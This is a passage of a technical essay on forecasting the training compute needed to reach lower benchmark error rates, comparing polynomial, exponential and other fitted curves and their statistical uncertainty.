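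In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) describe a database of learning curves for 28 algorithms on 265 datasets, mostly tabular and of modest size. They note that formulas with four constants seem to interpolate best. But for choosing which algorithm will perform best with more data, fitted formulas often do no better than picking the one ahead at the last observed point.

One reason is that some curves have shapes that the usual formulas can't produce. About 14% of the curves in the database get significantly worse at some point as the data grow or improve at an accelerating rate. The share is 28% for multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network. Yan and colleagues confirmed that such curves are significantly harder to fit. A curve that starts smoothly may therefore not continue smoothly, although these datasets are far smaller than those used in deep learning.

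Viering and Loog recommend fitting a curve to some of the points and testing it on the rest. For a forecast, this would naturally mean fitting the curve to the models that used less compute and predicting the error of those that used more. The R² values that Thompson and colleagues report come from the same models they used to fit the lines, so they don't test the lines on models left out of the fit.

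## How far apart are the forecasts, and why does the gap grow?

Thompson and colleagues extended both curves to a moderate and an ambitious target on each of the four benchmarks. The table lists their 2022 projections in FLOP, and the last column is the difference between the two exponents.

| Benchmark | Error rate | Polynomial | Exponential | Gap, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 9% (best in 2022) | 10^23 | 10^24 | 1 |
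| | 5% | 10^26 | 10^30 | 4 |
| | 1% | 10^33 | 10^92 | 59 |
| MS COCO | 38.7% (best in 2022) | 10^22 | 10^22 | 0 |
| | 30% | 10^23 | 10^24 | 1 |
| | 10% | 10^31 | 10^49 | 18 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 9.4% (best in 2022) | 10^22 | 10^22 | 0 |
| | 2% | 10^29 | 10^51 | 22 |
| | 1% | 10^32 | 10^88 | 56 |
| CoNLL 2003 | 5.4% (best in 2022) | 10^23 | 10^24 | 1 |
| | 2% | 10^39 | 10^61 | 22 |
| | 1% | 10^50 | 10^120 | 70 |

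At the best error rates of 2022, the polynomial and exponential curves are within about an order of magnitude of each other on every benchmark, but at the ambitious targets they are 18 to 70 orders of magnitude apart. In the 2020 version, the gap on ImageNet also grew, from 8 orders of magnitude at 5% error to 92 at 1%.

The 2022 rows show points on the curves, not the compute that the best models used. Recorded compute would be the same in both columns, but the printed figures for ImageNet and CoNLL differ tenfold.

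### Rebuilding the ImageNet curves

The polynomial column follows from the hardware-burden equation given earlier, solved for compute:

log C = (log(1/E) + 1.111)/0.093

With the printed slope, this comes close to all three exponents. The factor of 567 between 9% and 5% error implies a slightly more precise slope of 0.0927.

| Error rate | log(1/E) | log C, slope 0.093 | log C, slope 0.0927 | Published exponent |
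|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.046 | 23.2 | 23.3 | 23 |
| 5% | 1.301 | 25.9 | 26.0 | 26 |
| 1% | 2.000 | 33.5 | 33.6 | 33 |

The study seems to round its exponents down. The clearest example is MS COCO, where the published equation gives 10^23.95 for 30% error but the table lists 10^23. The polynomial estimate for 1% error on ImageNet is therefore closer to 3 or 4 × 10^33 than to 10^33.

Thompson and colleagues didn't publish the 2022 equation for the exponential curve, but we can recover it from two rows of their table. Between 9% and 1% error, 1/E rises by 88.9, from 11.1 to 100, while compute rises by 68 orders of magnitude. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about 1.3 to 1/E, and the equation is roughly 1/E = −20.3 + 1.31 log C.

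That calculation did not use the 5% row, so the row can serve as a check. The line gives 10^30.8 at 5%, and the table lists 10^30. For the moderate targets on the other three benchmarks, the same check gives exponents of 24.7, 51.1 and 61.1, where the table lists 24, 51 and 61. All four results are consistent with a straight line in 1/E if the table's exponents are rounded down.

The recovered line also stays close to the polynomial where there are many models. Between 25% and 12% error, the compute totals on the two ImageNet curves differ by at most a factor of about 1.8.

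### What the totals mean in money, carbon and chips

Thompson and colleagues also gave each projection as a cost in dollars and in pounds of carbon dioxide. For ImageNet, the figures are:

| Error rate | Cost, polynomial | Cost, exponential | CO2, polynomial | CO2, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | $10^6 | $10^7 | 10^5 lb | 10^6 lb |
| 5% | $10^9 | $10^14 | 10^8 lb | 10^13 lb |
| 1% | $10^16 | $10^75 | 10^16 lb | 10^74 lb |

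The conversion from compute to cost follows *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) and assumes that the model trains on V100s, graphics cards that NVIDIA introduced in 2017. Dividing the compute by the speed of one card gives card-hours, and multiplying those by the hourly rental price gives the cost. Strubell and colleagues used cloud prices of $0.74 an hour for a V100 that the provider can take back at any time and $2.48 for one on demand.

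A V100 can do roughly 15 trillion operations a second at standard precision, or 5.4 × 10^16 an hour. At that rate, 10^23 operations take about 1.9 million card-hours, which cost $1.4 million at the lower price. That is about 7 × 10^16 operations per dollar, close to the 10^17 or so that the published costs imply.

To estimate carbon emissions, Strubell and colleagues multiply the hours by the average power draw of the processors and memory. They add 58% for cooling and other overheads, then apply the US average of 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. In one of their examples, each V100 and its share of the server drew about 190 watts. At that rate, 1.9 million card-hours emit about 500,000 pounds of carbon dioxide.

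The 2022 version of the study keeps this method for the costs but takes its carbon figures from *Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances*, by Dodge, Prewitt and colleagues (2022). They recorded the electricity that graphics cards used while training 11 models and combined it with the local grid's emissions at the time. Emissions depended heavily on the data centre's region. The totals are underestimates because they leave out the rest of the server, the cooling and the manufacture of the chips. In one test, the graphics card used 74% of the server's electricity.

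Gwern, an independent writer on AI, argued in a comment on the forum post *Preprint The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* that the 2020 estimates ignore the emissions saved when a neural network replaces something that emits more, such as human work.

These problems matter for estimating total carbon emissions, but they barely affect the comparison between the curves. Cost and emissions are proportional to compute, so curves that differ by 59 orders of magnitude in operations also differ by about 59 orders of magnitude in dollars.

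The revision lowered the polynomial estimate of the cost of reaching 5% error from $100 billion in 2020 to about $1 billion in 2022. The 2021 article's figure matches the 2020 estimate. The 2020 and 2022 versions imply roughly the same number of operations per dollar, so the difference comes from the new fit. The 2022 exponential fit puts the cost at $100 trillion, about a year's output of the world economy.

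Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest training-compute estimate of any notable model, at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations. That is nine times the polynomial estimate for 5% error on ImageNet.

The exponential estimate for 5% error is far beyond any single training run. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, cites a count of more than 60 large data centres, some still under construction. Their capacity equals about 12 million of NVIDIA's H100 chips, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, which would put the world total at about 44 million H100s. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the reduced precision common in training, so all of them running at full speed for a year would do about 1.4 × 10^30 operations. At that rate, reaching 5% error would take four or five years on the exponential curve, and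 reaching 1% would take more than 2,000 years on the polynomial curve.

The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, and Epoch AI estimates about fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020. At 4.3-fold a year, the largest training run would reach the polynomial total for 1% error in about ten years and the exponential total in about a hundred. The hundred-year figure is only arithmetic, because nothing physical could keep growing that fast for so long.

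### Why the gap keeps growing

The reason for the divergence is clearest in the cost of each successive halving of the error. On the polynomial curve, every halving takes the same factor of about 1,800, or 3.2 orders of magnitude. On the exponential curve, going from an error rate E₀ to a lower rate E takes

(1/E − 1/E₀)/1.31

orders of magnitude, so each halving takes twice as many as the one before. With the linear-log form, each takes half as many.

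| Halving of the error | Linear-log | Polynomial | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% to 8% | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 8% to 4% | 1.2 | 3.2 | 9.6 |
| 4% to 2% | 0.6 | 3.2 | 19.1 |
| 2% to 1% | 0.3 | 3.2 | 38.3 |

The linear-log column uses the 2022 slope of 0.033, which Thompson and colleagues fitted to network operations rather than hardware burden, so its numbers are only roughly comparable with the others. The halving pattern doesn't depend on the slope, however.

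On the exponential curve, each halving of error adds about twice as many orders of magnitude of compute as the one before. Going from 8% to 4% multiplies compute by about 4 billion. Going from 4% to 2% multiplies it by about 10^19, roughly the square of that factor, and the next halving roughly squares it again. The polynomial curve adds a steady 3.2 orders of magnitude per halving, which soon becomes negligible by comparison. The gap between the curves therefore roughly doubles with each halving. It is about 59 orders of magnitude at 1% error and would be about 130 at 0.5%.

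The gap differs between benchmarks for the same reason. It depends on how far 1/E has to rise and how much compute each unit of that rise takes. CoNLL has the largest gap, even though its 1% target is a smaller cut in error than ImageNet's, because a tenfold increase in compute adds only about 0.85 to 1/E. On MS COCO, a tenfold increase adds even less, about 0.27. But its ambitious target is 10% error, so 1/E only has to rise from 2.6 to 10, and the gap is 18 orders of magnitude, compared with 59 on CoNLL.

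### The two published curves don't bound the answer

Other curves in the λ family described earlier give estimates below 10^33 and above 10^92, so these two estimates are not a low and a high case.

To compare the forms on equal terms, suppose that all three pass through 24% and 9% error on ImageNet, as in the comparison inside the data. On the hardware-burden polynomial, those error rates are 4.6 orders of magnitude of compute apart. Extending each curve below 9% takes this many further orders:

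| Target error | Linear-log | Polynomial | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 5% | 1.2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| 3% | 1.8 | 5.1 | 14.7 |
| 2% | 2.1 | 7.0 | 25.6 |
| 1% | 2.4 | 10.3 | 58.6 |

(The published exponential needs 68 further orders for 1%, not 59. Least squares didn't force it through these two points, and it came out less favourable.)

The linear-log curve reaches 1% error at about 4 × 10^25 operations, nearly eight orders of magnitude below the polynomial estimate and about a twentieth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. This forecast isn't very believable, because doubling the compute once more would bring the line to zero error, so the true curve would have to bend before then. But the true curve could follow the linear-log form for part of the way and bend late, in which case it would still reach 1% error with less compute than the polynomial predicts.

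For curves with other values of λ through the same two points, reaching 1% error would take 4.8 more orders of magnitude of compute if λ is 0.5, about 24 if λ is −0.5, and more than 400 if λ is −2, a value beyond the exponential case.

### Near and distant targets

For any curve through the two points, the distance still to go equals the distance already covered, 4.6 orders of magnitude, times a multiplier. The multiplier depends only on the functional form and the target. If f(E) is the quantity that makes the curve a straight line (E, log E or 1/E), the multiplier is

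(f(target) − f(9%))/(f(9%) − f(24%))

For 5% error, the value is 0.27 for the linear-log form, 0.60 for the polynomial and 1.28 for the exponential. For 1% error, the values are 0.53, 2.24 and 12.8. Only the 4.6 comes from the data, and the rest depends on which form the researcher chooses.

If better data changed the 4.6 by a fifth, the polynomial forecast for 1% error would move by about two orders of magnitude. Switching from the polynomial to the exponential moves it by 48 orders of magnitude, so a forecast that far out depends mostly on the choice of form. For 5% error, the same change in the data would move the polynomial forecast by half an order of magnitude, and switching forms moves it by three. The form still matters more at 5%, but the measurements also have a substantial effect.

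Researchers can also check the 5% forecasts. The three curves put that target at roughly 10^24, 10^26 and 10^29 operations, and developers have already trained models with more than the first two amounts. If a model reached 5% error with a known amount of compute, the result would be evidence for or against particular curves, allowing for the scatter between models. Researchers cannot check the published 1% totals this way, and if enough of ImageNet's labels are wrong, no amount of compute will reach 1%.

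The disagreement looks much smaller when the question is turned around, from the compute needed for a given error to the error expected from a given amount of compute. The published polynomial and the recovered exponential give these error rates for ImageNet:

| Training compute, FLOP | Polynomial | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 4.0% | 6.7% |
| 10^30 | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| 10^33 | 1.1% | 4.4% |

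Even at 10^33 operations, the predictions differ by a factor of four. The exponential curve is nearly flat by then, so a tenfold increase in compute lowers the error by only about a quarter of a percentage point. On this curve, reducing the error from 4.4% to 1% takes another 59 orders of magnitude more compute.

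## How uncertain is each forecast if its form is right?

Even if the polynomial form is correct, the forecast is uncertain because the scaling exponent is estimated from a limited number of models with scattered results. For the 2022 ImageNet fit against hardware burden, Thompson and colleagues estimated an exponent of 10.8, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.5 to 12.3. If the method's assumptions hold, 95% of intervals computed this way contain the true value.

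Going from 9% error to 1% multiplies 1/E by nine. The required increase in compute, in orders of magnitude, is the exponent times log₁₀ 9 (0.954), so the interval becomes 9.1 to 11.7 orders of magnitude. The two ends differ by a factor of nearly 500, which would make a large difference in cost, but the polynomial and exponential forecasts for the same target are 59 orders of magnitude apart.

| Benchmark | Models | Scaling exponent (95% interval) | Step in error | Orders of magnitude, polynomial | Gap between forms at the target |
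|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 104 | 10.8 (9.5–12.3) | 9% to 1% | 9.1–11.7 | 59 |
| MS COCO | 20 | 16.0 (13.0–21.3) | 38.7% to 10% | 7.6–12.5 | 18 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 12 | 10.5 (8.3–14.3) | 9.4% to 1% | 8.1–13.9 | 56 |
| CoNLL 2003 | 12 | 37.2 (20.4–200) | 5.4% to 1% | 15–146 | 70 |

CoNLL is the exception, because the interval for its polynomial forecast alone spans about 130 orders of magnitude, almost twice the gap between the forms. The slope of the fitted line is 0.027 with a standard error of 0.010, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.005 to 0.049. The exponent is one divided by the slope, so a slope close to zero gives an enormous exponent. A 99% interval would include zero, which means the data would be compatible with compute having no effect on error, and the exponent would have no upper limit. SQuAD also has only 12 models, but compute explains 87% of the variance there,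 so its slope is estimated much more precisely.

### The average line and a single model

These ranges allow for error in the slope but treat the starting point as known. A fuller calculation would estimate where the line reaches the target and how far a single model might be from the line.

Statisticians call this the calibration problem. In *The Prediction Properties of Inverse and Reverse Regression*, Parker, Vining and colleagues describe an example from NASA's research aircraft, where a sensor turns the angle of a control surface into an electrical signal. Engineers set known angles in the laboratory, record the signals and fit a line. In flight they work backwards from the signal to the angle. The compute forecasts have the same structure, with compute in place of the angle and error in place of the signal.

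The margin of error for the point where the average line reaches a target is approximately

t × (s/b) × √(1/n + d²/S)

Here b is the slope (0.093 for ImageNet), s is the residual standard error (0.062), n is the number of models (104), and t is about 1.98 for a 95% interval. The distance d runs from the average log C in the data to the forecast, and S is the sum of the models' squared distances from that average. For a single new model, the formula has an extra 1 under the square root. The published standard errors imply that the ImageNet models centre on about 10^20 FLOP and that S is about 107, which gives these margins:

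| Error rate | Compute on the line, FLOP | Margin for the average line, orders of magnitude | Margin for a single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 10^23.2 | ±0.4 | ±1.4 |
| 5% | 10^25.9 | ±0.8 | ±1.5 |
| 1% | 10^33.5 | ±1.7 | ±2.2 |

Near the data, most of the uncertainty about a single model comes from scatter. A typical model reaches its error rate with 4.6 times more or less compute than the line predicts, and more data would not change that. The uncertainty from the slope grows with d, so it makes up most of the total far from the data.

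The margins assume that the 104 models are independent. If they carry only as much information as 26 independent models, the margin for the line at 1% error doubles to about ±3.5 orders of magnitude.

Thompson and colleagues give no standard errors for the 2022 exponential fit, but we can estimate its margin of error because the slope's percentage margin in a straight-line fit depends only on R² and the number of models. If the exponential fit also had an R² of 0.70, its slope would be uncertain by about 13% either way, and the forecast for 1% error would run from about 10^84 to 10^102 FLOP. That range spans about five times as many orders of magnitude as the polynomial's because the exponential forecast is much further from the data. The two ranges are still almost 50 orders of magnitude apart.

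### Predicting error from compute, or compute from error

Thompson and colleagues fit a line that predicts error from compute, then solve the equation for compute. A researcher could also swap the variables and fit a line that predicts compute from error, which Parker and colleagues call reverse regression. The two methods give different forecasts unless every model is exactly on the line.

Write x for log C and y for log(1/E). Let Sxx and Syy be the sums of squared deviations of x and y from their averages, and Sxy the sum of the products of those deviations. The slope for predicting y from x is Sxy/Sxx, and the slope for predicting x from y is Sxy/Syy. Multiplying the two slopes gives Sxy²/(Sxx × Syy), which is R². So reverse regression gives an exponent equal to the original exponent times R². For ImageNet, this changes the forecast considerably:

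| | Error from compute, then solved for compute | Compute from error |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling exponent | 10.8 | 7.5 |
| Extra compute, 9% to 5% | about 560 times | about 85 times |
| Extra compute, 9% to 1% | 10.3 orders of magnitude | 7.2 orders of magnitude |
| Total for 1% error | 10^33.5 FLOP | 10^29.4 FLOP |

Changing the direction of the regression lowers the estimated total compute for 1% error by about four orders of magnitude, which is more than twice the margin of error for the average line. None of the study's confidence intervals account for this choice.

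Reverse regression makes sense for estimating the compute behind an existing model. If you know only the error rate of a model picked at random from the published ones, reverse regression gives the best straight-line estimate of its compute. It pulls the estimate towards the average compute in the sample, which is sensible when the model comes from that sample.

The pull towards the average biases forecasts for distant targets, and Parker and colleagues show that this bias grows with distance from the centre of the data. They also cite work by Berkson and Halperin showing that, in large samples, reverse regression has the smaller mean squared error only close to the average. The polynomial forecast for 1% error is about 13 standard deviations from the average compute of the ImageNet models. Thompson and colleagues' choice of regression direction is therefore easier to defend for their purpose,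 as long as the compute figures are accurate.

Solving for compute becomes unreliable when the data are very noisy. Parker and colleagues compared solving for x with reverse regression in simulated calibrations with six measurements between −1 and 1 and a true slope of 1. When the random error had a standard deviation of 0.1, the two methods gave 95% intervals of almost the same width, and both contained the true value about 95% of the time. When it was 0.5, the intervals at the ends of the 2-unit range were on average 6.5 units wide for solving for x and 2.9 for reverse regression. On the same scale, the scatter is about 0.3 for ImageNet, which has far more data points, and more than 0.5 for CoNLL.

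### Errors in the compute figures

The standard formulas assume that researchers know each model's compute exactly. The study's compute figures are reconstructions, and the effect of any errors on the slope depends on the kind of error.

In the simplest case, each estimate equals the true value plus independent random noise, which statisticians call classical error. The noise spreads the points out along the compute axis and flattens the fitted line. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* shows that the slope is multiplied by the reliability ratio, the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the measured ones. A flatter slope means a larger exponent, so random errors in compute make the forecasts too pessimistic.

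The ImageNet compute figures have a standard deviation of about one order of magnitude. If they were typically wrong by a factor of two, the reliability ratio would be about 0.91, and correcting for this would lower the exponent from 10.8 to 9.8. If they were typically wrong by a factor of three, the corrected exponent would be 8.4, and going from 9% to 1% error would take about 8 orders of magnitude more compute instead of 10.3.

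This gives reverse regression a second justification. It would give the correct exponent if all the scatter came from mistakes in the compute figures, whereas the original regression would if the compute figures were perfect. With classical error in compute and independent scatter in the error rates, the true exponent lies between 7.5 and 10.8, apart from sampling error.

Classical error also makes it harder to tell the forms apart. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* notes that this error makes a curved relationship look straighter. Noisy compute figures therefore hide some of the bend that separates the polynomial from the exponential. The paper also warns that errors that depend on the true value can bias a slope in either direction. That could happen with hardware burden if large clusters of chips are idle for a greater share of the time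 than small ones.

The ImageNet figures converted from network operations, about two thirds of the total, have a different kind of error, called Berkson error, in which the true values scatter around the assigned ones instead of the other way round. It also arises in regression calibration, a similar technique used in epidemiology, which *Regression analysis with categorized regression calibrated exposure* describes as predicting an unobserved variable and using the prediction in the main analysis. *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* explains that Berkson error doesn't bias the slope of a straight-line fit, although it does make an effect harder to detect.

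That holds only if the conversion line is right, and the line is fitted to just 11 models. With an R² of 0.84, the 95% interval for its slope is about 33% either way. The exponent for the converted models scales directly with that slope, and any error in the slope affects all of them at once, so adding more converted models wouldn't average it out. The published interval for the ImageNet exponent is only about 13% either way because it treats the converted values as measurements.

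Conversion may also make the overall fit look better than direct measurements would. Multiplying the logarithm of every compute figure by a constant and adding another constant leaves R² unchanged, so the converted models keep the fit they had with network operations. The similar R² values, 0.70 for hardware burden and 0.71 for network operations, are therefore unsurprising. They come largely from the same models, so they don't independently confirm each other.

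### How new data moved the forecasts

Comparing the two versions of the study directly tests how stable the forecasts are. In the second version, Thompson and colleagues lowered their estimate of the extra compute needed to reach 5% error on ImageNet by a factor of about 200.

| ImageNet, hardware burden | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 13 | 104, about two thirds of them converted |
| R², polynomial | 0.45 | 0.70 |
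| Lowest error so far | 11.5% | 9.0% |
| Scaling exponent | about 14 | 10.8 |
| Extra compute for 5% error | 10^5 times | 567 times |

Some of the change comes from progress in lowering the starting error. With the exponent kept at 14, starting from 9% instead of 11.5% cuts the extra compute from about 116,000 times to about 3,750 times. Lowering the exponent to 10.8 then cuts it to about 570 times. Measured in orders of magnitude, the lower starting error accounts for about two thirds of the revision when it is changed first, and about half when the exponent is changed first.

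The exponent fell mainly because the correlation between log C and log(1/E) became stronger. The exponent equals the spread of log C divided by the spread of log(1/E), then divided by this correlation. The ratio of the spreads barely changed, from about 9.4 to 9.0, while the correlation rose from 0.67 to 0.84. Since the converted models' tight fit came from network operations, the conversion may explain part of the more optimistic forecast. Under reverse regression, the exponent would have risen from about 6.3 to 7.5.

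The 2020 ImageNet forecast was so uncertain that the revision is no surprise. With 13 models, the 95% interval for the polynomial forecast of 1% error ran from roughly 10^30 to 10^87 FLOP, and the interval for the exponential forecast began at around 10^84. These figures come from an exact version of the calculation, because the symmetrical formula above fails when the slope is this uncertain. The two intervals overlapped in 2020, but no longer do with the larger sample.

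On the other benchmarks, the forecasts for the ambitious targets also changed a lot. The table converts the 2020 figures from billions of operations to single operations:

| Target | Models, 2020 and 2022 | Polynomial, 2020 | Polynomial, 2022 | Exponential, 2020 | Exponential, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1% | 13, 104 | 10^37 | 10^33 | 10^129 | 10^92 |
| MS COCO, 10% | 33, 20 | 10^53 | 10^31 | 10^116 | 10^49 |
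| SQuAD 1.1, 1% | 16, 12 | 10^27 | 10^32 | 10^49 | 10^88 |
| CoNLL 2003, 1% | 13, 12 | 10^70 | 10^50 | 10^190 | 10^120 |

The SQuAD rows use different measures of error. The 2020 version used the F1 score, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with an accepted one, while the 2022 version counted only exact matches as correct. A 1% error rate is therefore a harder target in the newer version.

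MS COCO gives the strongest reason to doubt the published intervals. Its polynomial forecast fell by 22 orders of magnitude between 2020 and 2022, more than the 18 that separate the polynomial and exponential forecasts in the 2022 table. The 2020 regression implies a 95% interval for the exponent from roughly 30 to more than 100, while the 2022 interval runs from 13.0 to 21.3. These intervals don't overlap, so if the exponent has a single true value, at least one interval missed it. Confidence intervals account for chance variation between samples of the same kind, but not for changes in which papers report their compute or how researchers estimate it.

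### Do the most efficient models follow a different line?

Every forecast so far follows the average model, but the first team to reach a new error rate will probably use an unusually efficient one. If the most efficient models also had a lower exponent, the average line would overstate the compute they need by a factor that grows as the target error rate falls.

Thompson and colleagues tested this with quantile regression. This method can fit a line so that about 10% of the models have lower errors than it predicts, rather than a line that follows the average. The line then estimates the error that the most efficient models achieve.

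In the 2020 version, the exponent was 11 for the most efficient models and 9 for the average. This suggested that the most efficient models needed a larger increase in compute for each improvement, but the 95% interval for the average was 7 to 13.9, so the difference could easily be due to chance. That analysis measured compute in a single pass through the network. The 2022 version used network operations over the whole of training and found almost no difference, with an exponent of 11.9 for the most efficient models and 12.1 for the average.

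The test covers only the slope and assumes the polynomial form, so it can't show whether the leading models follow an exponential curve. It also depends heavily on a few models, because only about eight of the 80 models in the 2022 data and about five of the 51 in the 2020 data would be below the 10% line.

At AlexNet's level of compute, the 2022 quantile line for efficient models gives an error of 21.1%, compared with 23.5% for the average line. The efficient models need about a quarter of the compute to reach the same error. Extending both lines to 1% error increases this advantage only to a factor of about seven, while reaching that error takes more than 10^15 times AlexNet's compute.

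## Do theory and controlled experiments favour one form?

Theory and controlled experiments both tend to favour the polynomial, but neither rules out the exponential. Learning theory sets a minimum rate at which compute must grow as error falls, and both published curves grow faster than that. When researchers train one type of model at many sizes, its loss usually follows a power law, though most of these experiments measure the loss of language models rather than the share of test items a model gets wrong. The best-known evidence for compute growing exponentially comes from fields such as chess and weather forecasting, and it supports a different curve from the one behind the 10^92 figure.

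### A minimum from learning theory

Thompson and colleagues argue that compute has to grow at least as the fourth power of performance. Performance here means one divided by the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared gap between a prediction and the true value. The argument has four steps:

1. RMSE falls at best in proportion to 1/√D, where D is the number of training examples. Halving it takes at least four times the data.
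2. The number of parameters, N (the values that training adjusts), has to grow at least in proportion to D, because neural networks benefit from having more parameters than training examples.
3. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so it grows at least as D².
4. D grows at least as the square of performance, so compute grows at least as the fourth power. Halving RMSE takes at least 16 times the compute.

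The authors call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate. They add that the true cost could be much higher, perhaps even exponential.

The third step holds well for language models, which are usually trained on each piece of text once. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) gives their training compute as about 6 × N × D. Image classifiers are often trained on the same pictures many times, which adds compute without adding data. ImageNet's training set has also stayed at about 1.2 million pictures, so teams lowered the error with larger networks, longer training and outside data. The argument therefore describes the ImageNet record only loosely.

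The second step is stronger than the calculation requires. Deep learning doesn't always need more parameters than data. NoisyStudent, the best ImageNet model when the first version of the study came out, had 480 million parameters, or about 400 per training picture, but large language models usually have fewer parameters than words of training text. The calculation only requires parameters and data to grow in proportion, and there is good evidence that they should. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, reanalysed the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained at many sizes on different amounts of text, and found that the best model size for a given budget grew as the square root of compute, so the data should grow at the same rate. If parameters only had to grow as the square root of the data, the minimum would be a third power.

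The first two steps are in tension. Thompson and colleagues illustrate the argument with linear regression, where RMSE is proportional to √(N/D). If N grows in proportion to D, that ratio stays constant and more data doesn't reduce the error. The argument therefore depends on regularization, which is any method that limits a model's use of unnecessary parameters. With the lasso, a standard regularization method, RMSE is proportional to √(s log N / D), where s is the number of parameters that matter. If s is fixed, the error falls almost as fast as 1/√D even when N grows in proportion to D.

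In a simulation in the study, only 10 of 1,000 parameters mattered. To reach a given accuracy, a model restricted to those 10 needed 15 observations, the lasso needed 175, and an ordinary regression on all 1,000 needed 1,500. Neural networks may behave like the lasso because training regularizes them, but this is an analogy. If ever rarer features matter as the error falls, the number of relevant parameters, s, also grows, and compute has to rise faster than the fourth power.

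### From squared error to wrong answers

The fitted curves use classification error, so the argument about RMSE also has to hold for classification error. In the 2020 version, Thompson and colleagues justify this by noting that the error rate can be related to mean squared error. Suppose the right answer for a picture is a list of 1,000 numbers, with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere, and the model's guess is a list in the same form. A wrong guess then has a squared error of 2 and a right one has 0, so the error rate is proportional to the *mean squared* error, which is the square of RMSE.

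If RMSE falls as 1/√D, the error rate falls as 1/D, and compute has to grow only as the square of 1/E. Halving the error rate would then take at least 4 times the compute instead of 16. The perceptron theory of Sorscher and colleagues, described earlier, gives the same 1/D rate for randomly chosen examples.

The 2022 version also extends the argument to any smooth measure of loss that averages over data points and converges as 1/√D. One such measure is cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers and language models are trained to minimize, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. The error rate isn't smooth, because a tiny change in a model's output can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Cross-entropy can also fall faster than 1/√D. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small language-model networks on an artificial prediction task, and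 the part of the loss that training could remove fell on average as 1/D^0.75.

For ImageNet, the choice between a second and a fourth power makes little practical difference. Going from 9% error to 1% would take at least 81 times the compute with a second power and at least about 6,600 times with a fourth, whereas the fitted polynomial requires about 10^10 times. Thompson and colleagues see this gap as a reason for hope, since it leaves room for more efficient methods, but a lower bound doesn't show that any method can reach it.

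Both published forms satisfy the bound, since the polynomial exponents are all above 10 and the exponential form eventually grows even faster. Only the linear-log form violates it, because it reaches zero error at a finite amount of compute.

### Power laws in controlled experiments

Within-model studies began before across-field ones. In 2017, Hestness and colleagues at Baidu trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasing amounts of data, and found that error fell as a power law. Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) fitted error as a joint function of model size and data, so that they could predict the error of larger training runs from small ones. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI found that the loss of language models follows power laws in compute, data and parameters.

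Later work mostly kept the form of the curve but revised its fitted values. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out the error floor, the loss that remains however large the model, can understate an exponent by more than a factor of two. The OpenAI and Chinchilla results disagree about how to divide compute between model size and data. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced this disagreement by changing whether the parameter count included the embeddings, the table that turns words into numbers. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) explains the disagreement differently, as two solutions to the same problem under different bottlenecks.

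Controlled experiments make a curve's shape much easier to identify because their points barely scatter. If the loss halves over the range of an experiment, neighbouring forms through the same endpoints differ by about 6% at the midpoint. That difference would be almost invisible on ImageNet, where published models scatter by more than 10%. In the artificial task of Barkeshli and colleagues, the power laws typically differed from the measured losses by only 0.0001 to 0.0003 units.

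They also compared the power laws with exponential curves. On one version of the task, the power law's mean squared error was about 7 times smaller than the exponential's when model size varied, and about 24 times smaller when the amount of data did. But their exponential was a + b × e^(−cx), which falls quickly, so the result isn't evidence against the exponential form in the compute forecasts, which falls much more slowly.

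The relevant test would compare a power law with the exponential form, which is a straight line in one over the loss. The two are harder to distinguish than the small scatter suggests, because a power law approaching a floor also flattens on logarithmic axes, much as the exponential form does. Most modern fits include a floor, so a good fit shows that a power law is adequate but not that the exponential form would fail.

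*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem, because slopes can differ between experimental regimes. A power law measured in small models is therefore good evidence about somewhat larger models but weaker evidence about models with ten orders of magnitude more compute.

### A twentieth power

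Even if the polynomial form is right, progress can require extremely large increases in compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues this from the OpenAI results. Loss was proportional to compute to the power −0.05, so if accuracy means one divided by the loss, compute grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. Data grows as the 11th power of accuracy, and parameters as the 13th.

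Ord calls this better than exponential growth, but adds that computer scientists would rarely consider a problem tractable if the resources it required rose so steeply. He also notes that the Chinchilla results bend away from a straight line in the unfavourable direction, which a floor could explain.

The exponent of 20 isn't directly comparable with the 10.8 for ImageNet, because loss and error rate are different quantities. At a loss of 6, the model typically gives the right next word a probability of about 0.25%, and at a loss of 3, about 5%. The million-fold increase in compute that halves the loss from 6 to 3 therefore multiplies the typical probability by 20. The OpenAI exponent also applies to the whole loss, including the part that no model can remove. When Liu and Gore subtract that part, the remaining loss is proportional to compute to the power −1/6, so halving it takes 64 times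 the compute.

A small fall in loss can also matter a great deal. Based on figures in the Forethought essay, training compute rose about 5,000-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4. With an exponent of 0.05, that would lower the loss by only about 35%. Yet Ord describes a very perceptible leap at each step. How loss translates into scores on particular tasks is a separate problem.

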